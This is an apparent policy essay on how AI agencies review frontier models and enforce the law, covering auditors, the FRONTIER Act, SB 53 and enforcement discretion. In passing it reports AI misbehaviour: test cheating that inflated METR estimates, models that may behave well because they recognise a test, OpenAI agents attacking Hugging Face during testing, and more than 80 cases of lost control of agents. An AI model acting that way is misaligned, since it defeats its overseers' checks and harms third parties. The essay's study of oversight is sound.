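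Ege, Glenn and Robinson (2020), in *Unexpected SEC Resource Constraints and Comment Letter Quality*, found that SEC staff wrote weaker letters questioning companies' regular reports when an unexpected rush of deal filings, such as share offerings, took up their time. Gunny and Hermis (2020), in *How Busyness Influences SEC Compliance Activities*, also link workload to how staff carry out these reviews. The letters are an imperfect measure of a review's depth, because a short one may mean that the reviewer was in a hurry or that the company's report was good.

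The depth of a review can vary even within one working day. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2020) analysed thousands of food-safety inspections. Inspectors reported fewer violations when they had spent more of the day inspecting, and when a visit might run past their usual finishing time. They reported more after visiting a place with poor compliance. An AI agency could reduce similar effects by not scheduling difficult tests at the end of a busy period, though one tiring afternoon may matter less in a review that lasts weeks.

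Together, these studies make it likely that workload changes the depth of compulsory reviews but not the number completed. They measure common mistakes, so they can't show how many catastrophes deeper AI reviews would prevent. Suppose an agency reviews 108 models a year, one in 100 could cause a catastrophe, and shorter reviews raise the chance of missing such a model from 10 to 30 per cent. The agency would then miss one about every three years instead of every nine. Even with the shorter reviews, it would have a 38 per cent chance of going three years without a miss, so it could easily conclude that they worked just as well.

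### Minimum content rules

**A list of required tests** would stop an agency from quietly skipping its biological weapons tests in a busy month. But the tests can become outdated within a year. Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* criticises Anthropic for releasing that model after it reached the top of the company's formal tests, a result that should mean either that the model has the ability being tested or that the tests are too easy. METR's experience shows how quickly tests can become outdated. Counting cheating as success raised its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes, which did not affect its conclusions. Seven months later, the same choice changed the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol more than twentyfold.

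Testers may also do no more than the required minimum, because a manager with a backlog has a strong reason to move them to the next model once they finish the required tests. Developers can also train their models for tests they know are coming. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits could become a "checkbox exercise" and want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria. Lawmakers could specify the questions a review must answer, such as whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon, and let the agency choose and replace the tests. The agency could also reserve perhaps a quarter of each review for work that isn't on any list, and withdraw a test when the best models score near its maximum.

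**A minimum access period** is harder to evade if the law defines when it begins. Twenty business days is about 28 calendar days, which would nearly fill the 30-day maximum in the June executive order. The period should start when testers receive the version the developer intends to release, and restart if a bug invalidates the results. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a 20-day period that restarted with the bug notice would have run until about 10 December, three weeks after METR published. A period that long would often be excessive for a small update. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for minor updates, grey-box access for significant jumps in capability and white-box access for the largest. The agency would need to do some early testing itself to decide which level applied.

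Fixed review periods can also become outdated. The Patent Office had left its time allowances largely unchanged since 1976, apart from adding two hours per application in 2010. Access to a model allows testers to work but doesn't ensure that they do, so an agency should record the hours they spend on each risk as well as the days the model was available.

The law could set a **stated level of confidence** that a review must reach, leaving the agency to choose the tests but requiring it to say when they fell short. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. Level 1 matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The two highest levels are not yet feasible, so a law that required them now would stop all releases or encourage auditors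 to overstate their results.

Numbers can help if the agency states what they measure. METR ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ten times on each of three scenarios designed to elicit murder, blackmail or a leak, and it never took the harmful action. At the 95 per cent confidence level, ten clean runs are still consistent with a true rate of up to 26 per cent in each scenario. Bringing that limit below 5 per cent would take 59 clean runs, and a model that did harm 5 per cent of the time would still have a 64 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 20 attempts. The extra runs would not show how the model would act in a fourth scenario, or whether it behaved well because it recognised the test.

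A confidence statement has little effect if a reviewer can write "low" and finish the review. The law could treat a review as unfinished when confidence in the answer to a required question is below a set minimum, so that the rules for missed deadlines apply. METR's time-horizon test of GPT-5.6 Sol would then leave its question unanswered, and someone would have to decide whether OpenAI's own scores and the general trend were enough to answer it.

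## Delegating review to developers and private auditors

An agency that can't finish its own tests often relies on someone else's, as METR did when it used OpenAI's benchmark scores to judge GPT-5.6 Sol. A law can also delegate the work from the start by letting a developer certify its own model under official supervision, requiring a private auditor to check the developer, or putting government staff inside the company.

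| | Developer certifies itself | Private auditor | Government staff inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer | The developer, sometimes with official approval | Usually the developer, sometimes from a licensed list | The agency |
| Who pays | The developer, through salaries | Usually the developer, through fees | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy |
| Who sees the evidence | The developer's employees; officials see what they pass on | The auditor, as far as the law or contract gives access | Officials, as far as the law gives access |
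| Who can stop a release | The agency, if the law requires its permission | Usually the agency or a court, after the auditor reports | The agency, if the law gives it that power |

In the first two arrangements, the official who can stop a release usually hasn't seen the evidence first-hand. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show that this can be disastrous even when the law requires approval before release.

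### What Boeing's regulator did not learn

Airlines can't fly a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified the design. The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees make many of the necessary findings on its behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the unit that did this, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. The FAA delegated more of the work as the 737 MAX project went on. By November 2016, it had handed Boeing 79 of the 91 certification plans, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

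The fatal flaw involved MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input. Boeing first designed it to move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and a faulty reading could set it off repeatedly.

The inspector general found that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing this change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not. An international panel of aviation regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, similarly concluded in 2019 that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through separate groups, so nobody there could properly assess the whole system.

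*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the House transportation committee's final report, describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety case assumed that pilots would react within four seconds, and the company didn't tell the FAA about the session. In 2013 Boeing staff decided to avoid presenting MCAS as a new function, partly because a new function could mean more certification work and pilot training. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed and did not inform the agency.

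Boeing paid these employees' salaries and decided their promotions. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. After the first, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and grounded it only after the second crash.

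Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA now approves the individual employees who act for it at large manufacturers and assigns its own advisers to them. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including changes to systems that can override the pilot, and face penalties for interfering with these employees' work. The FAA can't delegate findings on a critical design feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond to it.

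These changes address most of what went wrong with MCAS, but they can't remove the employer's influence. In February 2024 an expert panel created by the Act reported that Boeing's reorganised unit gave managers fewer opportunities to retaliate, but that some remained, particularly over pay and the ranking of staff for furloughs.

An AI law could easily repeat the MCAS mistake. Suppose a developer's safety team reports that a model works only for short periods under close supervision. A product team then gives it new tools and lets it run for days. If officials have seen only the safety team's report, they will approve the model based on an outdated description. A duty to disclose such changes would help, as would direct contact between officials and the engineers who make them.

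Delegating review would probably work less well in AI than in aviation. The FAA works from detailed design standards and decades of accident records, so an honest Boeing employee usually knows what counts as a failure. There is no agreement on how much risk is acceptable in AI, so an honest employee of an AI company may not know.

### Paying auditors differently in Gujarat

An outside auditor doesn't depend on the developer for a career but may depend on it for next year's contract. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from Gujarat, the Indian state whose pollution inspections were discussed earlier. The state required certain polluting plants to commission a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

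In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed these terms for about half of 473 plants. They randomly assigned auditors to plants and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technical staff did back-checks, revisiting a random sample of plants soon after the audits to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, the researchers also tied auditors' pay to their accuracy.

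Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, but back-checks found that 59 per cent did. Under the new terms, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't.

The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction. This modest change came from altering how auditors were chosen, paid and checked, while the pollution limits stayed the same.

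Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new terms, so it is hard to blame the false readings on a few dishonest firms or on a lack of skill. The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the treated plants received all the changes together.

### With five developers and a few auditors

Central payment would be the simplest part to copy. An agency could charge each developer a fixed levy and pay the auditors itself, and it would need to collect from only a handful of companies.

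Random assignment would be harder. Gujarat had enough auditors to spread across hundreds of plants. If only four firms were qualified to assess frontier developers, and two had recently advised Google, only the other two could be in the draw for Google. But the main benefit comes from taking the choice away from the developer, and an agency could do that with a fixed rotation. It would have to stagger the changes, because a new team might need months to understand a company's systems.

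Back-checks should work better for AI than they did in Gujarat on some findings and worse on others. A second team can rerun a hacking test on exactly the same model, whereas a plant's emissions may have changed since the auditor's visit. But the team can't re-measure a judgment that a company's managers take safety seriously. Paying auditors for accuracy would be the hardest Gujarat measure to copy, because officials often won't know the right answer.

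The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill both let developers pay auditors as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. That prevents a bonus for a clean report, but a developer can still hire someone else next time. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let *d* be the chance that an honest but unfavourable report loses the auditor its client, *V* the value of keeping that client, *q* the chance that a back-check exposes a false report, and *L* what exposure would cost the auditor. Money alone gives the auditor a reason to lie if:

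d × V > q × L

Suppose each client pays $10 million a year and would otherwise stay for four years, making the client's value, *V*, $40 million. If an unfavourable report carries a 50 per cent chance, *d*, of losing the client, reporting honestly costs the auditor $20 million on average. An auditor with two such clients would lose $80 million if it were caught lying and lost its licence, so back-checks would have to catch more than 25 per cent of false reports to make lying unprofitable. If the agency assigns the auditor, *d* falls to about zero and the auditor gains nothing by lying. A rule that only bans payment by result does not change *d*. The figures are invented, and auditors also care about their reputations and the truth.

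A small market also makes the threat to revoke a licence less credible. If two firms do all the assessments and one misreports, revoking its licence leaves developers with a single assessor. Financial regulators have worried about a similar problem since 2002, when the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed and left four large firms to audit most big public companies.

Brundage and colleagues propose rules against shopping for a favourable auditor, cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has overseen American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards.

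### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would set different rules for its annual audits and its licensed assessments. For the annual audit, neither the developer nor the auditor could hold a financial interest in the other. The auditor would have access to all the records, staff and systems it reasonably needed, but the developer could restrict note-taking and copying or require the auditor to work on site.

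The licensed assessors, known as independent verification organizations, would judge whether the largest developers' safeguards are good enough. The bill covers only a "handful of companies", according to a supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the assessors. The June discussion draft gave that job to CAISI, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of that draft.

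To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its tests and methods. It could lose the licence if its methods became obsolete, or if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards. In the second case, it could keep the licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make, which gives verifiers a good reason to record the problems they find.

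The verifier would send each report to Commerce and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't negotiate over a draft that officials never saw. The report would have to describe any material limits on the verifier's access. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it planned to respond, and the verifier another seven to say whether the plan was adequate. If new information undermined an earlier conclusion, the verifier would have seven days to report it.

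Even so, the bill as introduced in the House of Representatives has several weak points.

- The developer chooses its verifier and pays it. Commerce must write conflict-of-interest rules, but nothing in the bill stops a developer from replacing a strict verifier.
- The verifier doesn't have to examine models that the developer releases between its six-monthly reports.
- A developer must say what it will do about the verifier's recommendations, but the bill doesn't expressly oblige it to carry them out. Commerce's regulations could add that duty.
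- The duty to hire a verifier begins no earlier than a year after Commerce licenses the first one with capacity to take on the work. Commerce has 180 days to write the rules, so even a prompt start would take about 18 months. If nobody qualified for a licence, the duty would never begin.

The standard is also looser than it sounds. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, with both weighted by size and probability. On a literal reading, a model expected to bring $10 billion in benefits could pass despite a one-in-ten chance of causing $50 billion in damage, because the expected loss is $5 billion. The verifier would have to estimate the benefits as well as the danger, and much of the evidence on benefits would come from the developer.

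A verifier would also have broad immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes involving a model it had assessed. The exception covers death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Few firms might accept the work without immunity, since one claim could bankrupt them. But immunity leaves loss of the licence as the main penalty for careless work, and that threat is weak if there are few verifiers.

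Supporters think private verification can keep up with the technology. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill for leaving detailed technical standards out of the law. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, wants competing verifiers that improve their methods and answer for real-world results. Competition will improve quality only if verifiers gain business by finding more problems, and a developer choosing its own verifier may prefer one that finds fewer. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether the market has enough capacity and independence.

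### From a verifier's warning to a blocked model

Verifiers couldn't stop a release themselves. If one determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the model's development, deployment or internal use.

A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the bill. The Secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, ten times the maximum for breaching the audit rules.

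Anthropic has proposed a narrower power in a draft bill. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the company confirmed in October 2026 that it was circulating the bill in Congress. The text is not public, so the comparison below relies on press and law-firm accounts.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| Outside assessor | Licensed by Commerce, which approves its methods | Registered with Commerce |
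| 72 hours run from | The assessor's finding of imminent risk | Completion of the assessment |
| Dangers covered | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons; autonomous cyberattacks and some serious crimes; loss of control | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
| Harm threshold | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Who can block a model | The Commerce Secretary, with court review afterwards | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request |
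| Other federal agencies | Can't restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk | Can't suspend a model |

Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* says that evaluators would report within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The FRONTIER Act's deadline would run from the finding instead. The difference could matter a lot, because under the bill Reuters describes, an evaluator who found a serious danger in the first week of a six-week assessment could apparently wait five weeks before the 72 hours began.

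Requiring a judge's approval would protect developers from an official acting on a rumour or a grudge. Judges can issue emergency orders within hours, so this step need not be slow. But Commerce would have to gather evidence that could persuade a judge with no technical training, and it might hesitate to go to court with an uncertain test result. If the developer was about to publish the model's weights, a delay of a few days could be too long.

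Anthropic has an obvious interest in the outcome, since its draft seems designed to require a court order for any repeat of the Fable 5 directive, but that doesn't make the proposal wrong. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents leading developers have recently disclosed came close to the harm threshold. Because the threshold concerns future risk, officials could act before 50 people had died, but they would have to show that harm on that scale was foreseeable and imminent, which is difficult for a model that nobody has used yet.

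### State audits and the fight over pre-emption

Illinois already goes further than the federal government with SB 315, which provides for annual independent audits of large frontier developers. California's SB 53 requires no outside audit, but the state took up audit legislation in 2026.

Federal law could displace these duties. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations concerning third-party audits, incident reporting and disclosure of catastrophic risks. The summary from Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of that clause. Anthropic's draft would also override state audit rules, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

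This would create a gap if the state duties ended before the federal ones started. Federal annual audits would begin about a year after enactment, and licensed verification would begin later still. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement started.

On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that would let more protective state laws survive, but she had not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The revised bill would also require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The original bill will lapse in early January unless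 Congress passes it first.

### Evaluators inside the company

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to the idea, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that commitment.

An embedded evaluator could see what a visiting tester would miss. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, when no outsider was conducting a pre-release review. Someone with access to the company's logs might have noticed the agents' messages to one another. An embedded evaluator could also learn about a change like the one Boeing made to MCAS when engineers first discussed it.

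These promises are voluntary, and the evaluators would come from third parties, not the government. Unless the contracts say otherwise, the company could choose the evaluators, limit what they publish and end the arrangement. The evaluators would have no legal power to stop a release. A law could make these promises binding by guaranteeing evaluators access, protecting them from dismissal and letting them report directly to officials.

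Government staff already work this way elsewhere. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants. Agriculture Department inspectors work in slaughterhouses, where they can halt production and must approve meat before it can be sold. But someone who spends every day in a company may come to see things its way. In 2009 David Beim, a Columbia University professor, reviewed how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had supervised large banks before the financial crisis and found that its examiners had been too deferential to them. An AI agency would need to rotate its staff and have colleagues outside the company check their conclusions.

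### Could the government do it all?

Khan's point that there are only about five frontier developers seriously challenges the case for private verification. Delegation makes sense when an agency faces thousands of factories or aircraft parts, but five companies reporting twice a year would produce only ten regular assessments annually. Putting six government employees in each company would cost about $10.5 million a year, at the earlier estimate of $350,000 per technical employee. They would also need computing and support, but the number of companies alone doesn't make the task unmanageable.

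Delegation also reduces the government's need for expertise less than it seems to. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would have to decide whether a verifier's tests were adequate, notice when they became obsolete and act on warnings within days. Officials able to do this well could probably carry out many of the assessments themselves. Officials without that ability would depend on the verifiers much as the FAA depended on Boeing.

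Brundage and colleagues reply that society shouldn't rely entirely on governments to have the necessary expertise, capacity and agility. They are probably right about expertise for now, since private firms can pay more and CAISI has struggled to keep even its directors. Private firms may also adopt new tests faster. The FRONTIER Act wouldn't deliver that speed at first, because its verifiers wouldn't have to start work for at least 18 months.

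Political interference is the best reason to keep some of the work outside government. An administration would find it harder to punish a company if an independent assessor had published a favourable report. But private verifiers would still need a licence from a political appointee. The bill also lets the Secretary issue an emergency order without the agreement of the Under Secretary, who oversees the technical work. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment only if Commerce has already published relevant methods. A Secretary who published none could block a model with a written explanation but no technical assessment, and the developer would have to rely on the hearing and the courts.

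Because there are so few companies, Congress could split the work between government staff and private auditors. Government staff could test each model for the most dangerous capabilities before release, since they have the classified knowledge and the power to act. Auditors could examine the company's security, management and internal use of models, work that takes longer and depends less on classified knowledge. An agency would assign the auditors, pay them from a levy and try to reproduce a fifth of their checkable findings. With ten reports a year, it could check many more.

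## Decisions not to enforce

A developer that releases a model without a required review has broken the law, but nothing happens to it until an official decides to act. The official may not act because they are busy, consider the breach trivial or have orders to leave the company alone. Lawyers use the term "enforcement discretion" for this freedom to choose whether, when and against whom to act.

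### Five ways to leave a breach unpunished

| Decision | What officials do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Declining one case | Take no action against a particular company | A prosecutor reads a complaint about one launch and closes the file |
| General non-enforcement policy | Announce that they won't act against a whole class of breaches | President Trump's 2025 orders on TikTok |
| Grace period | Postpone penalties for everyone while a law is new | South Korea's pause on fines under its AI law |
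| Waiver | Excuse a company from the duty, using a power in the statute | The EPA's temporary waivers of fuel standards after hurricanes |
| Negotiated settlement | Drop or suspend a case in return for money or promises | Boeing's 2021 agreement over the 737 MAX |

Only a waiver lifts the duty itself. A settlement usually ends the case if the company keeps its promises. If an agency declines a case or adopts a general policy of non-enforcement, later officials can still act until the limitation period ends, which is five years for most federal civil penalties. A developer that skipped a review in 2026 while one administration was not enforcing the requirement could therefore face a penalty from the next.

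A president could suspend an AI review law through a general policy of not enforcing it, as Trump did with the TikTok law. That 2024 law barred app stores and hosting companies from carrying TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, with penalties of up to $5,000 per user. The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025. Three days later Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days, and he later extended the pause several times. The department assured Apple, Google and others in writing that they faced no liability, and the app was back in their stores by mid-February.

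Settlements can be almost as lenient as decisions not to enforce. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, and the Justice Department suspended a charge that the company had conspired to defraud the FAA over MCAS. Only about $244 million of that was a criminal penalty, and most of the rest was compensation for airlines. In 2024 the department found that Boeing had broken the agreement, but the following year it made another deal and asked the court to dismiss the case. The judge granted the request in November 2025, although he disagreed that dismissal served the public interest.

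A decision to decline a single case is the hardest for outsiders to detect. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would decide whether to act against a dangerous model, and its handling of a chip-export case has already caused a dispute. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, for suspected smuggling of restricted Nvidia chips. According to a New York Times investigation that Lau and colleagues summarise, the case went to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. Commerce says it followed proper procedure, but outsiders could not have distinguished a routine referral from a favour to a powerful company. Commerce put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, after weeks of press coverage.

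### What American courts will not review

In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution by lethal injection asked the FDA to act against the use of drugs it had never approved for executions. The agency refused, and they sued. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce. An agency has to judge whether a breach occurred, whether it would win, and whether its staff would do more good on another case, and the Court thought judges were poorly placed to second-guess those judgments. It also reasoned that an agency usually isn't coercing anyone when it declines to act.

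The prisoners pointed out that, under the drug statute, violators "shall be imprisoned" or fined. The Court replied that criminal laws commonly use this wording, and it found no sign that Congress meant to require prosecuting every offender. Similarly, a large developer that violates SB 53 "shall be subject to" a civil penalty, but only California's attorney general can sue for one, and nothing requires him to.

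Even a law providing that officials "shall" act may not compel them to do so. A Colorado law provided that police "shall arrest" people who violated certain restraining orders. Police in Castle Rock took no action when a mother repeatedly reported that her estranged husband had taken their three daughters, and he killed the girls. In *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), the Supreme Court held that she had no constitutionally protected right to have her restraining order enforced. It noted that American police have long had discretion even under laws that seem to leave them none.

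Under *Chaney*, courts can still review inaction if the statute tells the agency how to use its enforcement powers. The Court's example was the union election law in *Dunlop v. Bachowski* (1975). When a union member complained, the Labor Secretary had to investigate and, on finding probable cause to believe that a violation had occurred, sue within 60 days. Even there, judges could do little more than check the Secretary's written reasons for not suing. *Chaney* also left open whether courts can review inaction when an agency wrongly believes it has no jurisdiction, violates the Constitution, or adopts a general policy so extreme that it abdicates its responsibilities. Challengers have rarely won on the abdication argument.

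*United States v. Texas* (2023) added another obstacle to challenging non-enforcement in court. Texas and Louisiana challenged federal guidelines that prioritised arresting immigrants who were suspected terrorists, dangerous criminals or recent arrivals. Federal statutes stated that officials "shall" arrest wider groups. The Supreme Court ruled that the states lacked standing, the personal stake a plaintiff needs before a court will hear a case, because a plaintiff generally has no legally recognised interest in the prosecution of somebody else. The majority also stressed that no administration had ever had the resources to arrest everyone the statutes covered. It said that the result might differ if officials wholly abandoned their duties or if Congress expressly authorised such suits.

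A state that sued to make federal officials punish an AI developer would probably lose for the same reason, and so might a rival that had waited for its own review. Suits to compel the review follow somewhat different rules. Congress could make both kinds of suit more likely to succeed by copying the union-election law. For example, a statute could require Commerce, within ten days of learning about an unreviewed model, either to order the developer to suspend it or to publish its own reasons for not doing so. That wording would specify the official, the trigger, the action and the deadline. Officials could still be lenient in a deserving case, but they would have to defend that decision in public.

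### "May" and "shall" in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act explicitly gives the European Commission discretion over enforcement. Under Article 88, the Commission "shall have exclusive powers" to supervise general-purpose models, but the article doesn't require it to use them. The provisions that set out specific powers, from demanding documents to imposing fines, all use the word "may". If the Act's scientific panel of independent experts formally warns of a systemic risk, the Commission "may" use its powers to look into the warning. The Commission's binding duties mostly protect developers. For instance, before it fines a company, it has to share its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply.

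European courts have long accepted this kind of discretion. In *Automec* (1992), a competition case, the EU's lower court held that the Commission could set priorities and need not investigate every complaint. But the Commission had to consider the complaint carefully and give reasons for rejecting it, which is more than *Chaney* requires. A provision of the AI Act lets companies that build on a general-purpose model, but not the public, complain about the model's provider, so a similar duty to give reasons might protect those companies.

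The Commission has been able to fine companies only since August. In the previous year it had promised to treat companies that signed the code of practice as acting in good faith, and to help them comply if they didn't fully meet their commitments straight away. Four months is too short to judge what has replaced that approach, since even a prompt investigation would probably still be under way. The Act also gives companies until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. Legislators granted that delay, so the Commission isn't choosing to overlook a breach.

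### California's first year

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had launched its new model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without special safeguards that the company's own safety framework called for, according to Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026). The framework called for these safeguards, meant to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety work, once a model was rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI had given that rating.

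OpenAI replied that it had complied because it read the framework as requiring the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. But it called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had no definitive way to measure this ability, so it relied on substitute tests and expert judgment. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for working autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the launch. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

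The dispute exposes a weakness in making a company's own framework binding. The company writes the framework, so it benefits from vague wording. To win, the state would have to prove what the framework meant and what the model could do, and it could gain at most $1 million per violation. The law also exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, though this exemption protects a company accused of misleading the public more than one accused of ignoring its framework.

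Violations are also hard to detect. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement therefore depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. The law also gives private citizens no right to sue over a breach, as the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains, although whistleblowers can sue over retaliation.

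The attorney general, Rob Bonta, did sue OpenAI on 16 November, but over the Hugging Face attack. His office had opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena on the company around the beginning of October, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta called the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office of more than 80 occasions when the company lost control of agents during testing, but refused to give details of them all.

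The complaint's caption cites two older laws, one on unfair competition and one on public nuisance. The first covers unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so breaking another statute can support a claim under it. The choice of law affects the money at stake. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both named defendants, the total would be $400,000. But California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person a company misled, and a million misled users would bring the maximum to $2.5 billion per defendant. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and wants a judge to order changes in how the company works, according to the Associated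 Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has yet ruled on the state's claims. The objection has some merit on fairness grounds, but a prosecutor with limited staff has to choose a first case, and this attack had an identified victim and a detailed public record. Four days earlier, advocacy groups had filed their own unfair-competition suit against five AI companies (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

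California Attorney General Rob Bonta has said his office is "beefing up" its expertise through an AI oversight programme, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. The OpenAI complaint lists eight lawyers besides Bonta, which gives an idea of the staffing one large case requires.

In the Carnegie Endowment's November report, Ziosi and others describe SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law, meant above all to produce evidence about AI risks. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the results, and officials check the claims. If evidence is the aim, missing and false reports deserve the attorney general's attention first, because other officials will rely on what companies report. A dispute over what a framework meant is less urgent, as long as the company rewrites the ambiguous passage. Ziosi and others also say that California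 still has to decide how to triage incident reports, so officials may receive a warning and not examine it in time.

### South Korea's pause on fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of the largest models to identify and reduce risks, but the government said it would impose no fines for at least a year. It also planned to investigate only after serious harm, such as deaths or human rights violations.

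The pause weakens deterrence only slightly, since the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The loss of information may matter more, because if officials rarely investigate in the first year, then when fines become possible they will know little about which companies comply. Companies can also hope for an extension, since the pause is set to last "at least a year." A better grace period would have a fixed end and keep the duty to report in force from the first day, so that officials could learn about compliance before fines begin.

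### The Fable 5 directive

Officials can also use their discretion to restrict a model whose developer has not skipped any required review. The main American example is the export-control directive of 12 June 2026 against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Sexton cites a Wall Street Journal report that the directive followed talks between Amazon's chief executive and US officials. Amazon sells its own AI models but is also a large investor in Anthropic, so a wish to hurt a competitor is not an obvious explanation.

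The charge of unequal treatment rests on a comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Sexton considers similarly capable and which received no such order. He suggests that the administration may have been predisposed to punish Anthropic after its relationship with the Pentagon broke down. That suspicion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. His source for the models' similarity is a software company's comparison of them as coding tools, which is weak evidence of how easily users could bypass their safeguards. Officials had also received a specific warning about Fable 5. Sexton asks whether they would have acted on a similar warning about GPT-5.5, but he doesn't say that anyone gave one.

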